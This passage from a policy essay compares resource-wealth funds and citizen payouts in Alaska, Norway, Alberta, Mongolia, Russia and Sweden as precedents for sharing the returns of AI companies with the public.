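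Berman's estimate assumes that the dividend does not change people's other income, so it would be too high if people worked less because of the dividend and too low if local spending created jobs. It also covers only payments made before the cuts. A larger dividend would lift more people out of poverty, but the study does not show what else would change if the payment were large enough to live on.

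Alaska's model would also be hard to apply nationally, because Alaska has a large fund and few people. Paying $1,000 a year to each of roughly 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion. At Alaska's 5% withdrawal rate, that would take a $6.8 trillion fund, more than twice the combined value of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Ownership before drilling

Alaska owned the oil before any company drilled, so it did not have to show that its residents had made the oil or that drilling left them worse off. It charged a price, as any owner would, and a company that disliked the terms could stay away. The Zobels and Wielechowski sued over who should receive the money, and neither case threatened the state's right to collect it.

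No government owned the training corpus when developers copied it, as Alaska owned its oil. Some of the corpus belonged to authors, and much of the rest was free for anyone to use. A state that now wants a share of the returns has to tax the companies, require them to hand over stock, or establish that the corpus was already public property. The third option relies on arguments from common ownership, which support a much weaker claim than a deed does. The companies can also say that they invested without knowing about the charge, while Alaska's oil companies knew the royalty rate when they signed their leases.

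Governments own some things that developers will want, such as unpublished archives, health records, and land and power for data centres. They could lease these on Alaska's terms, with a royalty agreed before training starts, though records about private people would need safeguards that oil does not. The royalty would pay only for what the government supplied, not for the books and web pages that developers have already copied.

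## Oil wealth in Norway and Alberta

Norway and the Canadian province of Alberta owned most of their oil before companies drilled for it, and both set up funds to save part of the proceeds. Norway has about 5.6 million people and Alberta about 5 million. Norway's fund now holds about ninety times as much per resident as Alberta's.

### Norway's claim to the seabed

In May 1963 the Norwegian government proclaimed sovereignty over the seabed off its coast, and a law passed weeks later gave the state the rights to any minerals beneath it. A 1958 convention had recognised coastal states' rights over the continental shelf, the shallow seabed next to their land. That same year the Geological Survey of Norway advised the foreign ministry to discount the chance of finding coal, oil or sulphur on Norway's shelf. But in 1962 an American company, Phillips Petroleum, asked for exclusive rights to explore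 the shelf, and the government did not want to sign the whole area away. In 1965 Norway agreed with Britain and Denmark to set their sea boundaries halfway between the coasts. In 1969 Phillips, drilling under a Norwegian licence, found the giant Ekofisk field.

Norwegians did nothing to create this oil, and on Paine's principle it belonged just as much to a family in Mali. Norway gained title to it because of geography and because other governments recognised its claim. No convention assigns the AI training corpus to anyone in this way.

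Norway takes most of the profit from its oil through tax. An oil company that makes a $100 profit pays the ordinary company tax of 22%, then a special tax of 71.8% on the remaining $78, and keeps $22. It can deduct its costs, and if it loses money the state refunds most of the tax value of the loss. In effect the state pays for most of each well and collects most of what the well earns. A company that would have invested $100 to get back $130 without the tax instead invests about $22 to get back about $29, so its rate of return is roughly the same. A tax like this lets a government take economic rent without deterring much investment.

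Norway imposed the special tax in 1975, after the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Companies that had already invested on more favorable terms objected but stayed. This precedent weakens the argument that a levy on AI companies would be unfair because they invested before anyone announced it. But the oil could not leave Norway, whereas an AI developer can move its staff and model weights to another country. A tax like Norway's would also require the state to share companies' losses. Under such a tax, the state would have paid OpenAI roughly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

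Norway also became an owner in the industry. It founded the oil company Statoil, now Equinor, in 1972 and still holds 67% of it. Since 1985 the state has also held direct stakes in oil and gas fields, paying its share of the costs and collecting its share of the income. Critics of public shareholding in AI companies worry that a state will be too lenient in regulating companies it partly owns.

### The fund and its spending rule

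Parliament created the fund by law in 1990, but the government made no deposit until 1996 because it was spending all its oil revenue. Under the law, the state's oil revenue goes to the fund, and parliament decides each year how much to take back to cover the deficit in the rest of the budget. The state transfers only the difference. If it collects 600 billion kroner from oil and needs 500 billion to balance its budget, it deposits 100 billion. If it needs 700 billion, it withdraws 100 billion.

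Most of the money now in the fund came from investing. By June 2026 the state had paid in 6,285 billion kroner and withdrawn 687 billion, while the investments had earned 15,210 billion, according to *The investments*, the half-year accounts from Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of the central bank that runs the fund.

The 1990 law did not settle how much a government could spend. In 2001 a majority in parliament accepted a guideline that the state should spend, on average, only the fund's expected return after inflation. Politicians estimated that return at 4% a year, then lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017 because interest rates had fallen and they expected investments to earn less. Governments can spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom.

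On 30 September 2026 the fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), a report by Norway's public broadcaster. The rule works as follows:

3% × 22,014 billion = 660 billion kroner a year

That is about 118,000 kroner for each resident, or $12,500 at roughly 9.4 kroner to the dollar. The total would have been 881 billion kroner under the old 4% rule, so the reduction costs each current resident about $4,200 a year in public spending or lower taxes.

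The fund's value can change by more than a year's spending within a few months. EconoTimes' *Norway's Sovereign Wealth Fund Posts Negative 0.5% Q3 Return* (2026) reported that the fund's value fell by 670 billion kroner in the third quarter, 472 billion of that because the krone strengthened. A government that applied the percentage strictly every year would have to keep revising its hospital budgets, which is one reason the rule applies only on average.

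### Why Norwegians get no cheques

Norwegians receive the fund's money through hospitals, schools, pensions and lower taxes. The budget already relies on it, so a government that wanted to send each resident $12,500 would have to raise taxes or cut services by the same amount. Alaska faces that choice every year, but it hardly arises in Norway because residents have never had a payment that could be taken away.

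Norway also had an economic reason for caution. If a small country spends a very large sum at home, wages and prices rise and its other exporters struggle to compete. Norway therefore invests the whole fund abroad and brings the money home slowly.

Later generations benefit because the state tries to leave the principal alone. From 1998 to 2025, Norway's fund earned 4.3% a year after inflation and management costs, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*. If it keeps earning that much and governments spend 3% a year, the fund will grow by about 1.3% a year in real terms, and a child born today will be part-owner of a fund almost twice as large by the age of fifty. Much of the oil will probably be gone by then.

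Norway's spending rule may be too generous to future generations. Norwegians in 2076 will probably be richer than Norwegians today, so a poor pensioner in 2026 is in effect saving for people better off than she is. A defender of the rule can point out that nobody knows what the fund will earn, and that a government can make up for spending too little more easily than it can recover principal it has already spent.

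### Norway's income from AI companies

Norway already receives a good deal of the returns from AI. In June 2026 its oil fund held technology shares worth 5,288 billion kroner, or about $100,000 for each resident. Those shares had returned 25.3% in six months, producing more than half of the fund's gain on shares. In Norges Bank Investment Management's *Positive return on the fund's investments*, its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, gave particular credit to Asian technology companies. The accounts sort shares by industry, with no category for AI, so these figures include companies that have little to do with AI and omit some that spend heavily on it, such as Amazon.

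Norway bought these shares on the open market like any other investor and made no claim about who had written the training data. The price already reflects the profits sellers expect, so apart from the usual reward for bearing risk, the fund gains only when the companies do better than the market expected, and it loses when they do worse. Its deputy chief executive, Trond Grande, warned in October that a public backlash against AI, or an accident that slowed its adoption, would hurt share prices, according to 中财网's *全球最大主权财富基金三季度亏损近300亿美元，继续对大型科技股保持谨慎* (2026), a Chinese financial report. The fund holds slightly less of some large technology companies than their weight in its benchmark index.

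A country can buy shares in AI companies without settling who owns the training corpus, but it needs money to do so. Norway could afford this because of its oil, while a poor country such as Malawi could not.

### Alberta's promised dividend

In 1935, during the Depression, the radio preacher William Aberhart campaigned in Alberta on a promise to pay every adult in the province a dividend of $25 a month. He argued, following Douglas, that the public had inherited the knowledge behind modern industry, which Aberhart called its "cultural heritage". His new Social Credit party won 56 of the 63 seats in the legislature.

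Alberta had roughly 400,000 adults, so the dividend would have cost about $120 million a year, several times the provincial government's revenue. Douglas's followers expected to pay it with newly created credit instead of taxes, but Canada's constitution gives control of money and banking to the federal parliament.

In 1936 Aberhart's government issued its own $1 notes, called prosperity certificates, mainly to pay road workers. To keep a note valid, its holder had to buy a one-cent stamp every week and stick it on the back. After two years the holders would have paid $1.04 for stamps, enough for the government to redeem the note for a dollar. Many merchants refused the certificates, and the government withdrew them in 1937.

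Aberhart then turned to the banks, and in 1937 the legislature passed laws to bring them under provincial control and tax them heavily. The federal government struck down the first set, and the province's lieutenant governor withheld approval from three more bills, including one to restrict the press. In 1938 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that all three were beyond the province's powers, and nobody ever received the $25.

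The judges decided only which government could regulate banks and credit, not whether Albertans were heirs to human knowledge. Aberhart's scheme failed because it had no income to distribute. A campaign for an AI dividend would have the same problem if it promised payments from companies still losing money, though it could at least use the federal government's power to tax.

### The Heritage Fund

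Oil gave Alberta the income that Aberhart had lacked. Drillers made a major discovery near Leduc in 1947, and the province owned most of the mineral rights, which Ottawa had handed over in 1930. Social Credit, still in office, used oil revenue to pay eligible adults $20 in 1957 and $17.50 in 1958, each about what Aberhart had promised for a single month. It then dropped the payments and spent the money on public works.

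In 1976 Peter Lougheed's government set up the Alberta Heritage Savings Trust Fund with a first deposit of C$1.5 billion and a rule to add 30% of resource revenue each year. Norway took inspiration from the fund, according to a former Norwegian finance minister quoted in Global News' *Heritage Savings Trust Fund*.

The rule stood unchanged for six years. The government cut the share to 15% when resource revenue fell in 1982 and abolished the requirement after oil prices collapsed in 1986, according to the economic commentator Hill in *Alberta Government's New Budget Officially Puts a Halt to Heritage Fund Deposits* (2026). Provincial officials told a public meeting that from 1982 the government also moved most of the fund's investment income into the general budget (Legislative Assembly of Alberta, *Standing Committee on the Alberta Heritage Savings Trust Fund*, 2025). Apart from some deposits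 between 2005 and 2008, the government made no more until 2022.

In early 2006, with oil prices high again, Premier Ralph Klein's government sent every resident C$400. The payments cost about C$1.4 billion, almost as much as the fund's first deposit. They came from the budget surplus, so they gave Albertans no reason to care how the fund was doing.

The current government wants to rebuild the fund to C$250 billion by 2050. It deposited C$5.6 billion over four fiscal years and created a corporation to set investment policy at arm's length from ministers. Since 2023 the fund's income has stayed in the fund unless the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, authorises a withdrawal, according to the Government of Alberta's *Heritage Savings Trust Fund*. A future cabinet short of money could therefore resume the practice of 1982 without asking the legislature to change the law.

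Deposits into Alberta's Heritage Fund depend on budget surpluses. The February 2026 budget forecast a deficit and included no deposit. Oil prices then rose, and by November the government expected a C$8.5 billion surplus and record resource revenue of C$28.6 billion, according to the Government of Alberta's *Q2 update* (2026). The original rule, which reserved 30% of resource revenue, would put C$8.6 billion into the fund, slightly more than the whole surplus. The current rule reserves only half of a surplus, and the government may spend that half on debt or one-off projects instead. Hill (2025) argued in *Alberta Government Should Create Stricter Rules for Heritage Fund* that even these rules were easy to break.

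Alberta's target of C$250 billion by 2050 depends heavily on investment returns. The government expects the fund to reach C$36.2 billion by March 2027. With no further deposits, the fund would then have to earn about 8.8% a year to reach the target by March 2050. It was earning about 7% when the government announced the plan, with a target of 9%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alberta Targets $173 Billion Fund to Wean Itself Off Oil Revenue* (2025). At 7% it would reach only about C$172 billion, and the province would have to deposit roughly C$1.5 billion every year to close the gap. That is close to the province's average deposit over the last four years, but no Alberta government has kept up such deposits through a long slump.

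### Why the results differ

The table shows each fund's totals per person in US dollars, using today's population. The C$21 billion paid into Alberta's fund is an estimate based on officials' figures for the fund's value and the income it has kept. The estimate probably includes some investment gains.

| Per resident, in US dollars | Norway | Alberta |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in | $121,000 | $3,100 |
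| Taken out | $13,000 | $6,700 |
| Value in 2026 | $420,000 | $4,700 |

Alberta has taken about twice as much out of its fund as it put in. The Legislative Assembly of Alberta puts the fund's contribution to public spending at more than C$45.8 billion, which paid for hospitals and schools. But withdrawing money early gives up the returns it would have earned. A billion dollars left to earn 7% a year from 1986 would have grown to about $15 billion by 2026. Neither column includes oil revenue that the governments spent without passing it through their funds.

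Norway's high tax explains part of the gap, because it captures more of the profit on each barrel. Alberta also had less rent to collect because much of its oil is in sands that are expensive to work. But Alberta has deposited less than 5% of the resource revenue it did collect, according to Unpublished's *Alberta's fund a cautionary tale for Carney's national sovereign wealth fund* (2026). In 2022–23 it collected C$25.2 billion and deposited C$753 million, or 3%. If it had kept to 30% throughout, it would have deposited at least six times as much without raising royalties.

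Population growth explains very little of the difference between the two funds. Alberta's population has nearly tripled since 1976, while Norway's has grown by about 40%, so Alberta had more new schools and roads to build and now divides its fund among more people. But even divided among the 1.8 million people who lived in Alberta in 1976, the fund would come to less than $13,000 each.

Federal taxes cannot explain why Alberta saved so little of its oil royalties, because the royalties go to the province. Many Albertans nevertheless blame the federal government. Ottawa spends less in Alberta than it collects there, partly because it supports poorer provinces, and Albertans cannot save the oil income that leaves in federal taxes. Norway has no higher government to pay, but it has to pay for an army and everything else a national government does.

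What happens when politicians do nothing matters more than a savings rule's legal force. Norway's 3% guideline is not in its constitution, and parliament could abandon it at any time, but under the 1990 law, oil money goes to the fund unless parliament votes to take it out. In Alberta, oil money went to the budget, and saving required a decision that a government could put off in a bad year. Alaska's constitution protects deposits more strongly than the rules in Norway or Alberta do.

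Norway was also lucky in its timing. Alberta's fund was ten years old when oil prices collapsed in 1986, and the province still depended on oil for its ordinary spending. Norway was spending all its oil revenue then too, but had no fund to draw on. By the next comparable collapse, in 2014, Norway's fund was so large that the government could begin withdrawing money in 2016 without harming it much.

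The most convincing explanation is what voters expected from oil. Norwegians pay a 25% sales tax on most goods, while Alberta has no provincial sales tax. The Alberta government calculates that its lower taxes have saved residents and businesses about C$37 billion over two years, compared with the province with the next-lowest taxes. That is more than the Heritage Fund has accumulated in fifty years. Albertans have been receiving a kind of oil dividend all along, averaging about C$3,700 a year per person. It is larger for people and companies that would otherwise pay more tax, and future residents get none of it.

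Hill wants Alberta to pay a regular dividend from the fund's earnings so that voters will defend the fund, as Governor Hammond hoped in Alaska. The idea is plausible, and Alberta's one-off cheques did not test it fairly because they did not depend on the fund. But Norway built a far larger fund without paying a dividend, and Alaska's payments have not stopped legislators from neglecting the principal. An AI fund would face the pressure that defeated Alberta's. A government could always use the money to cut taxes or avoid raising them, and once its ordinary budget depended on AI revenue, starting to save would be very hard.

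## Shares and cash handed to citizens in Mongolia and Russia

Alberta paid for its C$400 cheques from an existing surplus, while Mongolia paid its citizens out of mining income it had not yet received. Russia gave its citizens claims on state companies instead of cash, and many soon sold or lost them.

### Mongolia's election promises

Mongolia has about 3.5 million people and very large deposits of coal and copper. Its politicians treated the minerals as the property of all citizens, so nobody had to prove a claim on them. *Resources-to-Cash* (Yeung and Howes, 2015) traces the country's cash payments to the 2004 election, when the Democratic Party promised 10,000 tugriks (about $8) a month for every child. The coalition that took office first paid $2.50 a month for children in poor families, then extended the payment to all children in 2006 as copper prices rose.

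Before Mongolia's 2008 election, the Democratic Party promised every citizen 1 million tugriks, or $855. The prime minister, who led the Mongolian People's Revolutionary Party, replied that the country could not afford it. Soon afterwards his party promised 1.5 million. Neither party explained where the money would come from, and the larger promise would have cost 65% of that year's GDP.

The two parties formed another coalition and adopted the larger promise. Then the price of copper collapsed, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent Mongolia money on condition that it give up universal payments. By late 2009 copper had recovered, and the government had signed an agreement to develop Oyu Tolgoi, one of the world's largest untouched copper deposits. In November parliament created the Human Development Fund to collect mining income and share it out. The law set no limit on what the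 fund could pay and allowed it to use loans and advance payments from mining companies.

### Spending the income of unfinished mines

The fund paid each registered citizen 70,000 tugriks in February 2010, 10,000 a month from August to December, and 21,000 (about $17) a month from January 2011 to June 2012. That came to 498,000 tugriks, or roughly $390. The government had agreed with protesters to provide the other million tugriks in kind, for example as tuition fees and housing deposits.

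In 2010 the fund paid out 324 billion tugriks, almost twice what it received from mining. In 2011 it spent almost 800 billion and received about 300 billion. It covered the gap by borrowing and taking advance payments, including $100 million from Ivanhoe Mines, the company developing Oyu Tolgoi. In 2012 Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, the state company that manages a huge coal deposit, put $310 million into the fund. The payment left the company technically insolvent. To keep operating, it borrowed from a state bank and sold coal in advance to a Chinese buyer at a steep discount, so Mongolians were in effect spending the coal income of later years.

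By 2012 the fund was spending up to 18% of all government revenue, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia’s Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments*. The fund left debts of 1.07 trillion tugriks, about 6% of GDP, which its successor finished repaying in 2019. Mongolia's public external debt rose from 30.8% of GDP in 2010 to 48.3% in 2012, but most of that increase probably came from other borrowing, including $1.5 billion of government bonds.

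Many Mongolians blamed the payments for rising prices. Consumer prices rose by about 10% in each of the first two years and by about 15% in 2012, but they had risen by about 25% in 2008, before the universal payments began. Yeung and Howes thought the payments probably added to inflation but did not measure by how much.

The payments greatly reduced poverty. Yeung and Howes estimated how many people would have been poor without the money by subtracting the payment from what each tenth of the population spent.

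| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash per person, in tugriks | 120,000 | 252,000 | 126,000 |
| Poverty rate | 38.7% | 33.7% | 21.6% |
| Estimated rate without the payments | 46.0% | 47.1% | 32.6% |

In 2011 the payment added an estimated 70% to the spending of the poorest tenth and 5% to that of the richest tenth. The estimate assumes that people spent all the money and worked as much as before, and it ignores any effect on prices. Most of the fall in poverty between 2011 and 2012 would have happened without the payments, because the economy was growing very fast.

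The cash payments ended because the mines were behind schedule and the fund could no longer cover the shortfall. In December 2011 parliament banned parties from campaigning on promises of cash from minerals, and early in 2012 it voted to replace the universal payment with a benefit for the poor. But the government kept paying everyone until June 2012, the month of the next election. From October it instead paid 20,000 tugriks a month for each child.

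Few people defended the universal payment by then. Some better-off Mongolians told Yeung and Howes that they had not bothered to collect it, while for the poorest families it had become a main source of income. In Sant Maral Foundation polls, the share of respondents who preferred direct payments as the use of mining wealth peaked at about 20% and fell to about 10% by 2014. Public investment and long-term spending on health and education were each about four times as popular. People had protested whenever a payment was late, but they wanted the money on time, and their protests did little to protect the fund.

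### The Tavan Tolgoi shares

In 2011 the government also decided to give citizens 20% of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, the coal company whose money it was using for the cash payments. Each citizen received 1,072 shares. The government planned to float another 20% on stock exchanges, which would have given the shares a market price, but it had not done so by 2020.

Citizens could sell their shares only to the state, which tended to buy shortly before elections. Just before the 2012 election, elderly people had to exchange theirs for 1 million tugriks each. Students could trade half of theirs for tuition fees. Before the 2016 election, anyone could sell about a third of theirs for 300,426 tugriks.

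The company announced its first payment to citizens in 2020, again a few months before an election. About 1.08 million people still had all 1,072 of their shares, and each was due 96,480 tugriks ($34). At that rate, the pensioners had received more than ten years of dividends in advance, so it isn't clear that they made a bad trade.

The shares gave people a reason to watch the company. A "1,072 shares" movement demanded open shareholder meetings and detailed accounts, and the company set up an information centre and a hotline. But the state held almost 85% of the company and decided how much it would pay shareholders, so they could complain but not outvote the government. They also could not sell their shares.

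### The 2024 fund and its first test

In April 2024 parliament tried to prevent a repeat by dividing mining income among three funds under the *Law of Mongolia on National Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Legalinfo.mn, 2024). The Future Heritage Fund receives 65% of the royalties left after other allocations and invests them abroad. The Development Fund pays for public projects, but only if the budget is in surplus and mineral prices are higher than planned. The Savings Fund receives dividends from the state's stakes of up to 34% in mining companies and credits them to an account in each citizen's name.

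The Savings Fund's listed sources, unlike the Human Development Fund's, do not include loans or advance payments. Citizens can use their accounts only for health, education and housing, and the government may not move money from one fund to another. The Ministry of Labour and Social Protection's *Every Citizen in Mongolia Now Has an Accumulation Account* announced a first credit of 135,000 tugriks to each of 3.5 million people. For now the balances are only electronic records, and their owners can start using them in 2030, according to the Mongolian news report *2030 онд иргэн бүрт ₮10 сая хуримтлагдана* (Shuud.mn, 2026).

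Oyu Tolgoi expects to pay its first shareholder dividend in 2027, and the government forecasts 3 trillion tugriks for the state's stake. Under the 2024 law, that money belongs in the Savings Fund. The government first proposed a one-off law to spend two-thirds of it on power, schools and other projects, but withdrew the bill in October after an online poll. Of the 95,621 participants, 58% wanted health, education or housing support through the Savings Fund and 26% wanted to leave the money saved, the public broadcaster МҮОНРТ reported in *Нийгмийн болон суурь дэд бүтцийн тулгамдаж буй асуудлыг шийдвэрлэх тухай хуулийн төслийг* (2026).

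In Mongolia, 100,094 people signed a petition for cash from the Oyu Tolgoi mine's dividend, and President Khurelsukh backed the idea. His finance minister conceded that it would raise inflation, according to Unen.mn's *У.Хүрэлсүх* (2026). The central bank expects a payout to add between 1 and 1.8 percentage points to inflation by late 2027. On 3 December two parliamentary committees asked the government to submit a one-off law to pay the money out. The petition's figure of 857,000 tugriks (about $250) per person is the forecast dividend divided by the population, and the real amount depends on the mine's 2026 accounts. A presidential election is due in February, according to Shuud.mn's *Оюу толгой"-н ногдол ашгийг иргэдэд хүртээхийн тулд хуулиа өөрчлөх шаардлагатай* (2026).

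Mongolia has at least not borrowed against the money this time. But its 2024 rules are an ordinary law, which parliament can override with another, much as Alaska's legislators can ignore their dividend formula.

### Russia's vouchers

The Soviet state had owned almost all of Russia's industry. Generations of Russians had built the factories, whereas nobody made Mongolia's copper, so the Russians' claim was more like a claim on the training corpus than a claim on minerals is. It also led to a dispute similar to the one over the corpus. Workers thought a factory should go to the people who worked there, while a teacher or an army doctor had no factory to claim and could ask only for an equal share of everything.

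From October 1992 every Russian citizen, including children, could collect a voucher for a fee of 25 roubles, and about 145 million people did so. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, about $30 at the time. Officials calculated this by dividing roughly a third of the book value of state enterprises by the population. Anatoly Chubais, the privatisation minister, predicted that a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars.

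A Russian voucher was a certificate that its holder could exchange for shares until the middle of 1994. Holders could bid with it at an auction, use it to buy shares in their own workplace, hand it to an investment fund or sell it to anyone. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, wiping out most families' savings, so many people needed money immediately. Holders sold roughly a quarter of the vouchers for cash, often to street dealers. A voucher's price ranged from about $4 to $20. Even at $20, all the vouchers together were worth only $2.9 billion.

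About 600 voucher funds took in roughly 45 million more vouchers. The funds were a sound idea, because a pensioner in a small town could not judge a steelworks, and a fund could spread her voucher over many companies. But the state barely supervised them. Some advertised returns they could never have paid, some vanished, and in others the managers sold the best shares cheaply to their friends. Most investors received little or nothing.

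Employees did better at first. In about three-quarters of companies, they chose a scheme that let them buy 51% of the shares at a low price, and by 1994 managers and workers together owned about two-thirds of the typical privatised company. Managers then bought out many of the workers, some of whom had not been paid for months.

### Vouchers and the loans-for-shares auctions

Writers often blame Russia's vouchers for its oligarchs. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), which opposes giving AI shares directly to individuals, says Russian citizens' shares were bought up cheaply within weeks and passed through corrupt auctions. That account conflates two separate events, the purchases and the auctions.

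Russia's loans-for-shares auctions took place in late 1995, more than a year after the vouchers had expired. The government borrowed roughly $800 million from Russian banks and pledged its stakes in about a dozen companies, including the oil company Yukos and the metals producer Norilsk Nickel. It did not repay the loans, and bankers who had helped run the auctions ended up with the shares for far less than they were worth. Because those stakes had belonged to the state, the auctions could have gone ahead in the same way even if Russia had banned the sale of vouchers.

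The voucher programme still has defenders. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, economists who worked on it, argued in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) that the state had already lost control of its factories to their managers, who were stripping them of assets. In their view, selling the factories for cash would have favoured officials, criminals and foreigners, since ordinary people had no savings. Vouchers, they argued, gave everyone something and let the reformers move before their opponents could stop them. They also wanted people to be able to sell, so that shares could reach owners with the money and motive to improve a company.

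They are probably right that the alternative was not an orderly state sector, and by mid-1994 the programme had privatised about 15,000 companies. Their argument for letting people sell vouchers freely is weaker. Most shares went to insiders, who had little wish to replace themselves, and the dealers who bought vouchers from poor families were not usually the best people to run a steelworks. Giving everyone a voucher also meant little when each was worth $4 to $20.

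### Preventing a repeat

A country can avoid Mongolia's mistake by paying out only money its fund has received and forbidding the fund to borrow. If Mongolia had done this in 2011, and had cut all the fund's spending equally, the monthly payment would have been about 8,000 tugriks instead of 21,000, and it would have lifted far fewer people out of poverty. The payment would also have risen and fallen with the price of copper. A fund can smooth payments by paying out a percentage of its average value, as Alaska does, but it first has to build up savings, so people who are poor now have to wait.

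A fund that held shares in AI companies still losing money could pay a yearly dividend only by selling some of the shares or borrowing against them. Selling a small percentage each year would be safe enough, but a government that had promised a fixed sum before an election would be tempted to borrow.

The Russian problem is harder, because a poor person who sells early may be acting sensibly. Suppose a share will pay $10 a year indefinitely. It is worth $200 to an investor content with a 5% return, but only $20 to a family that has to borrow at 50% a year to buy food. If a dealer offers the family $60, both sides gain, and the shares end up with people who were already rich. The family gets less if, like most Russians in 1993, it does not know what the share is worth and everyone else is selling too.

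A ban on selling keeps the shares widely spread, but it leaves the family with $10 a year and no $60 from a sale. Mongolians waited nine years for their first payment, and the state, the only permitted buyer, could choose the price and the date. A temporary ban, or a limit on how much people may sell each year, would give a market time to develop, though the poorest would still sell first. Alaskans avoid the problem because they own no shares and only collect payments as they come. But they cannot turn future payments into capital to start a business, and legislators can cut the payments. Advocates of universal basic capital for AI, who want people to own assets as well as receive an income, would have to choose among these drawbacks or let a collective body hold the shares, as Sweden tried to do.

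The two remedies can also work against each other. People who cannot sell their shares profit from them only through dividends, and if the shares pay none for years, politicians have a strong incentive to offer cash early. Mongolia's government did so before the 2012 and 2016 elections, when it bought back citizens' coal shares.

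## Sweden's wage-earner funds

Rudolf Meidner, an economist at Sweden's largest trade union confederation, LO, wanted employees to own the country's companies collectively, with no one able to sell their stake. His 1975–76 plan would have required companies to issue new shares every year to union-run funds. It is the closest precedent for what some people now propose for AI companies.

### Wages that workers did not ask for

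From the 1950s, LO and the employers' confederation negotiated pay for most of the country at once. LO wanted the same pay for the same kind of work, regardless of how well the employer was doing. Suppose a car maker could afford 60 kronor an hour and a textile mill only 40, and the agreement sets 50 for both. The mill modernises or closes, and the state helps its workers move to stronger firms. The car maker keeps 10 kronor an hour that its workers might have won by bargaining alone.

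Meidner (1978) explained the dilemma in *Employee Investment Funds*, the English edition of his report. When workers in successful firms held back their wage demands, low-paid people elsewhere gained nothing, and the owners' profits rose. Members complained about this at LO's 1971 congress, which asked for a study. Meidner aimed to support the wage policy, stop wealth from concentrating among existing shareholders, and give employees more influence. He also accepted that his solution must not reduce investment, raise prices or create new pay gaps between workers. The last condition ruled out paying each company's staff a share of its profit, because the car workers would then have pulled ahead of the mill workers again.

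In one respect LO had a firmer claim than the people whose writing trained AI models, because it could point to pay agreements in which its members had accepted less than some of them could have won. But nobody knew how much less. Westerberg (2022), in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*, notes that strong companies short of staff often paid above the agreed rate, so part of the supposed excess profit had already gone to their workers. Meidner also proposed that the shares belong to employees as a group, rather than repaying the particular people who had held back.

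### The arithmetic of new shares

*Contradictions of Social Democracy* (Ikebe, 2022) describes the plan in detail. Each year, every company with more than 50 or 100 employees would issue new shares worth 20% of its pre-tax profit and keep the cash. Local unions would cast the first 20% of the votes, and funds for each industry, with union-elected boards, would cast the rest. The dividends would pay for workers' education, research and culture.

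Suppose a company has 100 shares worth 1 million kronor each and earns 10 million, a profit rate of 10%. It gives the fund two new shares. The other owners still hold 100 shares, but out of 102, so their part of the company shrinks by a factor of 1/1.02. If this happens every year:

other owners' part after *n* years = (1 / 1.02)ⁿ

At 2% growth a year, the number of shares almost exactly doubles in 35 years, and the funds then own half the company. They reach half sooner in a more profitable company.

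| Profit rate | Funds' share after 10 years | Funds' share after 20 years | Years until the funds hold half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 18% | 70 |
| 10% | 18% | 33% | 35 |
| 15% | 26% | 45% | 23 |
| 20% | 32% | 54% | 18 |

LO's own estimates for the last three rows were 35, 25 and 20 years. Employees at the car maker Volvo would have had a majority within twenty years, according to OnLabor's *A Swedish Answer to Labor's $8 Trillion Question*.

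The old owners would have lost control much faster than they lost money. If the company in the example reinvested all its profit, it would grow by 10% a year, and the value of their shrinking stake would still grow by nearly 8% a year.

The result also depends on how the law values the new shares. Meidner's group based the value on the company's assets instead of its stock market price, because large shareholders could manipulate prices on a small exchange. Investors today often value a technology company at 25 times its yearly profit or more. At that market price, shares worth 20% of a year's profit would be 0.8% of the company, and the funds would need 87 years to reach half. A company with no profit would issue no new shares, so OpenAI would not yet have issued any. The bill to take half the stock of AI companies at once avoids that problem.

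Meidner had considered giving workers individual savings instead. On a research trip in 1974, his train stopped at Heidelberg beside a bank advertisement showing a worker with a share certificate. His co-author, Anna Hedborg, asked whether that was what he wanted, and he said no. He thought that if individuals could sell their shares, the shares would gradually return to the wealthy and employees would never control anything.

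### How the plan shrank

LO's congress adopted the plan in June 1976, and the delegates sang the *Internationale*. Three months later LO's ally, the Social Democratic Party, lost power after 44 years. nordics.info's *Wage earner funds in Sweden, 1960s & 70s* lists the funds among the causes of the defeat. Ikebe doubts that they mattered much, since the party's vote share fell by only 0.8 percentage points and the biggest shift was towards the Centre Party, which opposed nuclear power.

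The Social Democratic leaders had never liked the plan. In February 1978 a joint group from LO and the party published a weaker version, which exempted companies with fewer than 500 employees and let parliament reconsider the 20% rate every five years. In June the party's board rejected even that. Olof Palme, the party leader, told the board that the party had never decided it wanted wage earners to own most of the country's firms.

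The party lost again in 1979. By 1981 its chief economic spokesman, Kjell-Olof Feldt, had produced a very different plan, under which companies would pay cash into the funds, which would buy shares on the stock market. Feldt wanted more investment and lower wage demands, and he hoped workers would accept smaller raises if part of the resulting profit went to the funds.

The employers fought this mild version much harder than they had fought the original. In 1982 they spent about 60 million kronor on their campaign, more than all the political parties together spent on that year's election. Between September 1981 and August 1982, public opposition to the funds rose from 38% to 57%, and support fell from 27% to 15%. The Social Democrats won the election anyway. Voters ranked the funds only sixth among the issues, and a Swedish political science article, *Några drag i den aktuella fonddebatten*,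 concluded that the election was hardly a real vote on them.

### The law of 1983

The new government set up five regional funds, financed by a 0.2% increase in employers' pension contributions and a 20% tax on company profits above a threshold. Each fund would receive about 400 million kronor a year until 1990. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, and it could pass at most half of its votes to the local union. The government appointed the boards, and in practice seven of every nine members came from the unions.

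Under these limits, the five funds together could hold at most 40% of a company's votes, and they never had nearly enough money to do that in many companies. The law nevertheless provoked one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history. On 4 October 1983, when parliament opened, between 75,000 and 100,000 people marched through Stockholm. Many owned small businesses, and the organisers had hired buses, trains and planes to bring people from all over the country.

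Parliament passed the law in December by 164 votes to 158, with the communists abstaining. During the debate a press photographer photographed Feldt, by then finance minister, writing a rude verse about the funds he was defending. A few years later the communist leader, Werner, complained in a parliamentary motion, *Samhällsfonder inför 1990-talet*, that almost nothing of the original idea survived except the name.

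### Returns, influence and investment

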